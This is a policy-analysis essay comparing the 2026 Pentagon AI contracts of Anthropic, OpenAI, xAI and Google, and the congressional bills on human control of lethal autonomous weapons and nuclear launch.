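Elon Musk's xAI was the first company to accept the Pentagon's terms for classified work. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its model. The Pentagon was also hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI, though one source said OpenAI was still "not close" to a deal.

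Four days later OpenAI had one. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that day that he shared Anthropic's red lines. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but that was no longer true by the end of the week.

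OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The part of the contract it quotes begins by allowing "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow mostly refer to existing rules.

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the company's model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the clause seems to let the model direct a weapon where Directive 3000.09 lets that weapon choose its own targets. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. In the published text, though, only the directive has a date, and the date appears in the sentence on testing, not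 the one on human control. The date matters because Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and orders it had just listed, so it added almost nothing to existing limits. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger passage, which bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The government can lawfully buy such data, so this passage forbids something the law allows. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it, because an analyst who searches a bulk dataset for foreigners and finds Americans in it could argue that the surveillance was neither. OpenAI also said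 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

The March amendment is hard to reconcile with how the Pentagon had just treated Anthropic. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), Emil Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of purchased data on Americans, such as their locations, web browsing and finances. Three days later, the Pentagon agreed to a written limit with OpenAI on the same kind of data. Officials may have thought OpenAI's qualifiers made the limit harmless, or they may have wanted to avoid a second dispute that week. Either way, the Pentagon was more willing to accept limits than Hegseth's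 speeches suggested, at least from a supplier that had first accepted the words "all lawful purposes".

OpenAI also relied on technical controls, which Anthropic did not have. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update at its "full discretion", and its own security-cleared engineers help the government use them. OpenAI argued that this gave its agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's. The argument has merit, because a contractual ban is weak if the supplier cannot see a breach. OpenAI also claimed that its model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would need software on the device itself. This is less convincing, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working data link.

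Google's agreement, which followed in late April, says that its system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance without suitable human oversight and control. It also mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not. But "should not" is advice, and *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He also warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, so other clauses might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

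| Company | "Lawful use" | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Refused | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No control once deployed |
| **xAI** | Accepted by 23 February | No published limit | No published limit | No published terms |
| **OpenAI** | Accepted 27 February | Ban on deliberate surveillance, even with bought data | Ban only where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps control |
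| **Google** | Accepted by 28 April | "Should not be used for", without oversight | "Should not be used for", without oversight | Google adjusts them on request |

OpenAI got stronger terms than xAI, which had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, so the terms did not steadily weaken and competition alone did not set them. Google's weaker terms better fit the argument that competition defeats restraint by one company. Two rivals had already accepted "all lawful use" when Google signed, and Google said in a statement that it was proud to join "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

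On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* presents the agreements as a way to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, but gives no contract terms. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full texts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

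Few of the eight suppliers could replace Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply much of the cloud computing on which models run. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* noted that Reflection had not yet released a model. Nvidia's Nemotron models may matter more in the long run. They are open, so the Pentagon can inspect and modify them, and a developer's usage policy matters less when the customer has its own copy of the model.

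Some of the rivals replacing Anthropic also owned part of it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in court on 22 April, disclosed that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of the company's stock. They stood to gain from the work Anthropic lost, but as shareholders they also stood to lose from the damage to the company.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems. The court's injunction of 26 March suspended the designation but let the Pentagon change suppliers. In early May, Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* carried a Reuters report that Pentagon staff and contractors were reluctant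 to give up Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. On 10 September, when Michael gave reporters the 90% figure for classified work, he added that everything on Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence data, had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported him saying that Maven users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But the BBC's sources said that Claude had been in use until the week before, including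 in operations against Iran, and was still part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

Michael had a strong reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may not have known the latest situation. But several gave the same account, and the Pentagon issued its statement only after the BBC had asked. The safest conclusion is that replacing Claude took a little over seven months, more than five weeks longer than Hegseth's six-month deadline allowed.

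The Pentagon got through seven months of depending on Anthropic after calling it a security risk, even though the United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the designation. The next refusal may be easier to handle, because by 2027 the Pentagon will probably have two or three alternatives already running. New suppliers told Reuters that the military had cut the time needed to clear them for secret networks from 18 months or more to under three. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

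The exception is a model that no other company can match. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The District Court cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around that time. In May Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but described Mythos as a "separate national security moment". Whether rivals are close substitutes can therefore change with each new model.

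After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, so in that case the use did happen anyway. But moving work to other suppliers does not in itself show that a disputed use went ahead. In 2026, the disputed uses were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and no public evidence has emerged that the Pentagon has used another company's model for either. Such evidence might not emerge even if it had, because the networks are classified.

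### What refusal cost Anthropic, and what it gained

Most of the available figures come from Anthropic executives' statements to the court in March, which Reuters listed in a report that The Standard published as *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The head of Anthropic's public-sector business expected it to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. If defence contractors also left, more than half a billion dollars of yearly public-sector revenue could shrink or disappear. The finance chief thought the government's actions could cut the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

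Some of the damage was to ordinary commercial business. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions stalled, and one financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract. A partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected business.

Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for urgent help, so it had an incentive to make them large. CBS News reported that Amodei told the public "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected". The forecasts and his statement could both be true, because a few large customers can account for a lot of revenue, and because the finance chief had allowed for customers reading Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings in its broadest sense. The injunction then limited the ban's effects, and Anthropic may never have lost close to the larger sums. There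 is better evidence that defence companies left. One investor, J2 Ventures, said that ten companies in its portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

If the forecasts are even roughly right, the Pentagon's own business was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Anthropic's coding assistant alone earns billions of dollars a year, so the risk of losing $150 million in contracts gave the company little reason to yield. A ban that frightened banks was a much greater threat.

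The gains are harder to count. LightSource reported that on 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Free downloads bring in little money directly, and one day's ranking doesn't show how many people kept using the app. Some ChatGPT customers also boycotted it over OpenAI's deal, but Nolan doesn't say how many.

In its April brief, Anthropic listed among its supporters in court employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations, and noted that nobody had filed in support of the government. Microsoft submitted a proposed brief supporting Anthropic in the California case on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, and signed an agreement with the Pentagon seven weeks later. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain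 risk, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

This support was mostly for Anthropic's right to refuse without punishment, rather than for its two restrictions. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier can believe that the Pentagon should not have punished Anthropic and still be glad to take over its contracts. The support did not bring back the Pentagon's business, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported.

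### What employees could still change

Employees had the most influence at OpenAI, where the backlash was quick and public. Staff objected, customers left and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The amendment on bought data came three days after the original agreement. Staff and customers together probably won the strongest limit in any of the published terms, though it is hard to separate their effects.

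More than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified work. The number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Google signed the agreement a day after the employees sent the letter, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

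Several things had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal, and thought Google was hoping people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI. If so, this fits the pattern suggested by the earlier example, in which dropping a safeguard does a company less harm once another company has done so first.

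Staff pressure can therefore still make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard, but mainly when the company acts early and in public rather than saying nothing until it has signed the contract.

### How far one dispute can settle the question

The premise that rivals will take the work has the strongest support, because three other developers accepted "lawful use" within about two months and Claude was gone by October. The premise that the buyer wants fewer limits also holds, though the Pentagon did accept a few. The prediction that every supplier will give way failed, since Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon still found the one or two good suppliers it needed.

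Anthropic's losses are not a reliable guide to what a company would normally lose by refusing. The District Court found that the government had punished the company largely for criticising it in public, and had failed to show that it would have taken the same measures over the contract position alone. A company that quietly declined the Pentagon's terms might have lost only a contract, and some companies may well have done so without anyone outside noticing. Warren asked Hegseth whether talks with any other developers had failed. The answer matters because a record made up of announced deals and one well-known dispute leaves out any quiet refusals.

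Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse. It had large commercial revenue, a model that the Pentagon could not replace quickly, and staff who had joined a company that advertised its concern with safety. A start-up that depends on defence contracts would have none of these advantages, and its investors might replace a chief executive who refused. The dispute shows that a rich company can keep a restriction if it accepts the consequences, but this is weak evidence about what most suppliers would do.

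The buyer was also unusual. Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a matter of principle, and Trump attacked Anthropic by name. By early October Trump had met Amodei twice in a week and called him "great", although the Pentagon had just finished removing his company's products. A less combative secretary might have accepted Anthropic's two restrictions, as the Pentagon had done until autumn 2025. The same companies, competing for the same contracts, would then have had much less reason to drop their own restrictions.

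## Human judgment over lethal force and nuclear launch

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare lasted only as long as the Pentagon was willing to agree to it. A statute could last longer, and by July 2026 members of Congress had put forward at least eight proposals on how involved people must be when the US military uses AI in lethal force. Most require human judgment, control or responsibility in some form. Those terms can mean very different things, so a weapon that meets one standard can easily fail another.

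### Five standards of human control

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy radar trucks. The drone can recognise the trucks by itself, and the commander lets it search a 20-kilometre square for one hour.

If the law requires a human in the loop, a drone that finds a truck must send a picture to an operator and wait for approval before it fires. If the law requires a human to supervise, often called being "on the loop", the drone reports what it has found and attacks unless the operator stops it. The two arrangements look much the same when everything works, but if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming and doesn't respond, only the supervised drone attacks.

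The standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires neither arrangement. The commander used judgment in choosing the drone, the square and the hour, and the Pentagon may consider that enough. There is a decent argument for this flexibility, since one rule has to cover torpedoes, missile interceptors and drones, which don't all suit the same degree of human involvement. But the phrase works badly as a legal limit. If Congress doesn't define "appropriate", the Pentagon will, and the law may then forbid little that the Pentagon wants to do.

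Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". A coalition of faith leaders asked Congress in April to require it for AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The phrase concerns the quality of a person's control more than its timing. An operator who approves every picture without looking is in the loop but has no meaningful control. A commander who knows that the target area contains only enemy radar trucks might have meaningful control even if nobody contacts the drone after launch. This standard seems closer to what people care about, but it is hard to write into law because somebody has to decide how much the commander must know.

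"Ultimate human responsibility" is a newer phrase, at least in these bills. In ordinary English, responsibility means answering for a result, and people can be responsible for things they did not control, like a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is more demanding. It defines the phrase as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency", which includes understanding the context in which the weapon operates, being able to intervene, and ensuring that its use is legal. Much of this definition still concerns what a person could do, so an operator who could have stopped an attack but wasn't watching would arguably still have had the ability.

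### What the Senate bills require

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first of the eight texts in March. Her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The directive's phrase does not mention supervision, but adding it may not make the bill stricter, because "appropriate levels" seems to apply to both nouns and the Pentagon could decide that the appropriate level of supervision for some weapons is none.

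Senator Slotkin's office defends the rule in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) by arguing that the level at which the military places a decision determines who answers for it, so people must remain accountable for decisions to kill. In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, the office also says the bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", which is true only if launching the drone counts as authorizing everything it later attacks. A useful but easily missed provision ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive as it stood in January 2023, so Hegseth could not loosen that part of the bill by rewriting the directive.

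Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) comes closest to a ban. The Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ an autonomous weapon system" unless the weapon fell under one of a few exceptions, mostly defensive, or Congress specifically approved it. According to her office's 2026 summary, the bill uses the directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The radar-hunting drone would therefore be illegal, but one sent to hit a truck that an operator had already picked would be legal.

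Gillibrand's bill would prohibit a class of weapons that current policy allows, and none of the other four Senate bills goes that far. González, a critic of military AI quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That is right about AI in general, since even Gillibrand's bill lets AI recommend people and places to strike.

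Gillibrand's bill also describes the person in charge in more detail than most bills do. It would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable decision-maker for risky uses of AI, including target recommendation. That person would need the commander's intent in writing, training in how the system fails, and, as far as is technically feasible, enough information to understand the basis for the system's important outputs. They would also need the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system when law, policy or circumstances require it, so a stop button they had no time to press would not be enough.

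Kelly's bill (S. 4682), which he wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, requires a weapon design that "enables commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. But each of these requirements is qualified by the phrase "when appropriate given system design", and all of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first phrase is close to circular, because if engineers design a missile that nobody can recall, the Pentagon can say recalling it is not appropriate given the design. The bill also sets out how the Pentagon would certify weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so Kelly evidently did not mean to forbid them.

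Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), or HALO Act, has the widest definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, such a weapon must both select and engage targets by itself, but under HALO it need only "identify, select, or engage" them. Most of HALO's rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. HALO could therefore cover a missile whose software ranks targets for a person to choose from, although the missile would not be an autonomous weapon under the directive. However, the bill exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets.

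HALO also requires the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. This person "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", which would make it difficult for a general to blame the software or a junior operator after a bad strike. The weakness is that HALO defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could easily be a general responsible for thousands of strikes across a region. A general can set the rules for a class of strikes but can't look at each one, and officers much further down will usually know more about any particular target.

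### A bill to "maximize uses" of autonomy

The bill that most influenced the Senate's defence policy bill was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced on 8 June. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". The same sentence requires "continuous and rigorous human oversight", so it does not tell commanders to remove people wherever they can. Still, a law meant to restrain military AI would begin by telling the Pentagon to use as much of it as practicable, and a department that wants fewer limits would surely quote that line.

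Coons and Reed try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never clearly did, by dividing weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose "little to no risk to human life or safety" if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. The levels describe how dangerous a weapon is rather than what a person has to do, and the bill never requires more of the operator at Level 2. Nearly all armed weapons would be at Level 2 anyway, because they could kill someone if they malfunctioned.

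The bill has a similar pair of levels for other AI capabilities, but there Level 2 does have a consequence, which is a privacy assessment.

Other parts of the bill give people more specific duties. Personnel must "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon the military has deployed, and operators must keep a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended or illegal ways. If taken seriously, these duties matter more than the two levels. They amount to a supervision standard, which exempts an unmonitored weapon if the Secretary of Defense judges it safer than the supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects.

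S. 4784, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA, combines the two Democratic approaches. Liang reports that it mostly follows Coons and Reed, including the policy to "maximize uses", and takes substantial parts from Kelly and Subramanyam, so it requires both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility". The second phrase adds most if the requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control omit Kelly's qualifier about system design, which would make them much less binding on the Pentagon.

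The committee described its text as "specifying standards for human judgment", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) went further and called it essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The second description is accurate if readers notice the condition. The radar-hunting drone could be legal under this text, since the Pentagon may decide that choosing the area and time was enough judgment.

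### What the House texts require

In July, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett announced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), with Democrat Valerie Foushee as a cosponsor. Axios reported that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", oversight would satisfy the rule even if nobody approved each strike. Oversight is the least demanding of the three and might mean only that somebody was watching.

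The bill's sponsors have described its standard in several ways. The official title refers to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), from Congressman Barrett's office, refers to "meaningful human oversight" in one sentence and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the next. The sponsors may see these as the same idea, but a court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably distinguish them and look for the one that is easiest to meet.

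But this bill also contains the most concrete duty in the eight texts. For five years after it became law, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. An inspector could later check whether they did, which is much harder with a duty to exercise judgment.

The House committee's version of the NDAA, H.R. 8800, leaves most of the work to the Pentagon. Liang calls it the "sparer" text and says it requires the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the issues in the Senate version. The House then amended the bill on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. One amendment from Barrett, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have prohibited AI in "offensive lethal force by autonomous weapon systems without appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "offensive"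 excludes missile defence from the ban, though armies often disagree about which of their operations are offensive.

| Text | Main rule on lethal force | What it covers | Nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Autonomous weapons | No AI in "launching or detonating" |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | No autonomous weapons, with exceptions | Autonomous weapons, and AI that supports lethal targeting | No AI in choosing targets, launching or detonating |
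| Kelly, S. 4682 | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | None |
| Schiff (HALO), S. 4697 | Commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI | A human stays in the chain that informs and carries out the president's decisions |
| Coons-Reed, S. 4707 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", sorted by risk | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | No AI for "the decision to initiate the launch" |
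| Senate NDAA, S. 4784 | Both "appropriate levels" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Autonomous weapons and military AI | No AI for the decision to launch or detonate |
| Beyer-Barrett, H.R. 9729 | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" | Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons | None reported |
| House NDAA, H.R. 8800 | Pentagon must update its directive | Left largely to the Pentagon | None reported |

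None of the five Senate bills sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of evidence. A fixed number of seconds would be a poor rule, because it would be too long when a missile is incoming and far too short when the target is a house in a city. Testing whether operators have enough time to think would be better. Under HALO, the Pentagon "may" include such tests but does not have to.

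### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack five particular tanks. Halfway there, jamming cuts its connection to the operator. When the drone arrives, its sensors detect the five tanks and a second column that nobody had mentioned.

HALO deals with this most directly. An uncrewed weapon that loses communications must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not "previously selected". The drone could attack the five tanks but not the second column.

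The answer is less clear if the commander ordered an attack on any tank of a certain model. HALO's rule covers individual targets, specific groups and "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. A lawyer for the Pentagon could argue that the operator had selected the type in advance, so the drone may keep looking for tanks to attack. A stricter lawyer would reply that nobody had selected this individual tank. The stricter reading fits the rest of the bill better, but Schiff could have removed the doubt by ending the sentence earlier.

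Gillibrand's bill reaches a similar result by regulating the drone's design. It allows a semi-autonomous weapon only if its designers did not intend any of its modes to work autonomously. If the drone's software switches to hunting for targets on its own when it loses contact, the military could not field the drone, even if the link never failed.

Under Coons and Reed's bill, the drone must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. If the commander allowed attacks on any tank in the area, the drone could apparently attack the second column without contacting anyone. But that seems to conflict with the duty to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons, since nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its link. The bill does not explain which rule takes priority when an enemy jams the signal.

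Kelly's bill calls for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control of a jammed weapon. That is reasonable for a weapon with a backup channel, but an operator can't take manual control of a drone that receives no signals. The sensible fail-safe would be for the drone to return home or circle until the link comes back, but Kelly's bill requires neither. Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

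The stricter rules have a military disadvantage, because an enemy who can jam the drone can also stop it from attacking the second column. Commanders want autonomy precisely for when communications fail, so the choice of standard matters most to them in this case.

### A ship under missile attack

Almost nobody wants a human to approve every shot in missile defence. Suppose ten missiles appear 24 kilometres from a destroyer, flying just above the water at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 80 seconds. An officer who had to approve each interception would have an average of less than eight seconds per missile, because the interceptors also need time to reach them. With a strict in-the-loop rule, the ship might well be sunk.

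The bills mostly avoid this result. Gillibrand's allows supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks, which involve more missiles than people can handle one by one. Coons and Reed's exempts similar systems from its rules on oversight and review, and Axios reported that Beyer and Barrett's exempts missile defence. Kelly's protects interceptors as long as human supervision "remains part of the operational design". Slotkin's has no such exception, but shooting down an uncrewed missile is hardly "lethal force" in the ordinary sense.

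The proposals differ when a ship has no crew, which is likely to become more common. Coons and Reed exempt supervised systems that protect autonomous vessels. Gillibrand's exception covers only platforms "with onboard personnel", and her separate exception for intercepting surface-to-air missiles doesn't cover missiles aimed at ships. Under her proposal, an uncrewed ship could therefore not defend itself with an autonomous gun unless Congress approved the weapon. This may be deliberate, since there is no crew to save, or it may be an accident of copying a rule that the Pentagon wrote mainly for crewed ships.

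The bills also differ on piloted aircraft, although they treat incoming missiles in much the same way. Gillibrand's bill lets these defences fire at "materiel" targets, which include military aircraft but not individuals. An automatic defence could therefore shoot down a military jet with a pilot in it during a saturation attack. HALO's exception for defences with no time for human approval does not apply if someone's death is a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

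Missile defence is a good argument against requiring approval of every engagement, but none of these texts requires that for defences of this kind, so it is a weak argument against legislating at all.

### A target list approved in seconds

In the hardest case, software recommends the targets but the weapons are not autonomous. Suppose the software combines satellite images, intercepted calls and old records, and gives an officer a list of 200 targets to approve for strikes by ordinary missiles. Reviewing the list would take about 33 minutes at ten seconds per target, or almost 17 hours at five minutes per target. A human would have approved every strike, but the software may have made most of the decisions.

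The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made this a practical question. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek report from November, describes how the military used Maven, the Palantir platform that had run on Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target carefully at that pace would require a great many people. Individual approvals may have taken longer than 86 seconds, because many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

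One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India.

There is much better evidence for the deaths and the heavy use of Maven than for any link between them. The public does not know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long they looked at it. Officials may have an interest in blaming software for human mistakes, and Palantir has an interest in showing that its software was not at fault.

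Claude's role in the strike is also unclear, though Maven was reportedly running it at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. His answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because an officer with ten seconds per target also makes the final decision. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have stopped the military from using Claude to help choose targets for people to approve.

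Most of the bills would do little about such a list. The ban in Slotkin's bill covers lethal force by autonomous weapons, so it would not cover a missile fired at a building that an officer has approved as a target. Coons and Reed's ban has the same limit. Their review rules mention AI capabilities but exempt systems "that are not weapon systems". HALO requires operators to "analyze the output" of weapons that use AI to recommend targets, which is what this case needs. But HALO has the same exemption, so the Pentagon could argue that the law doesn't cover Maven because it is a data platform. That argument would fail if Congress treated targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, as CSIS has proposed.

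Gillibrand's bill applies most clearly because it covers AI that supports lethal targeting, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation". It makes it policy that AI may not replace "accountable human judgment" in decisions to use force. The officer would need training, access to the reasons for the recommendation where possible, and a real ability to stop the process. Approving 200 targets in half an hour looks inconsistent with that policy, although the bill sets no minimum review time.

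Beyer and Barrett's requirement to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source would at least slow the officer down. Whether it would prevent a mistake depends on the source. If the press reports about outdated intelligence in Minab are right, the error may have been in records people compiled. An officer who checked the software's suggestion against the same old records would have found that they agreed. The rule would work better if the second source also had to be recent and independent of the data the software used.

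Kelly's bill and HALO both require records of how a target was selected and what the operators did, in enough detail to review the attack later. If rules like these had covered Maven, investigators could look up what the software had recommended and what the officer had opened before approving it. The records would not have saved anyone in Minab, but they would make it much easier to find out whether the software, the records or the officer was at fault.

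### Nuclear launch, detonation and targeting

There is more agreement about nuclear weapons. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and Republican Representative Ken Buck introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous weapon system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected or engaged targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control", according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023).

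The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Common Dreams, had already promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for every step critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The 2023 bill would have made that promise law, so that a later administration could not quietly drop it. The bill never left committee, and BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) lists it as dead from January 2025.

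Four of the five Senate bills of 2026 revive the idea, as does the Senate committee's NDAA text, but they restrict AI at different steps. Slotkin's bill prohibits AI in "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Coons and Reed's bill prohibits it for "the decision to initiate the launch", and the committee's version adds detonation. All of these would presumably rule out a machine that decided to launch and then launched by itself, which is what most people fear.

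The bills' wording matters more when people and software share the work. If the president orders a launch and AI carries it out, Slotkin's bill forbids this, while Coons and Reed's seems to allow it because a person made the decision. If AI makes the decision and officers carry it out by hand, Coons and Reed's bill forbids this, but Slotkin's does not clearly forbid it. Slotkin's office says her bill ensures that the decision rests "solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines". She could achieve that more reliably by adding the word "decision" to the bill.

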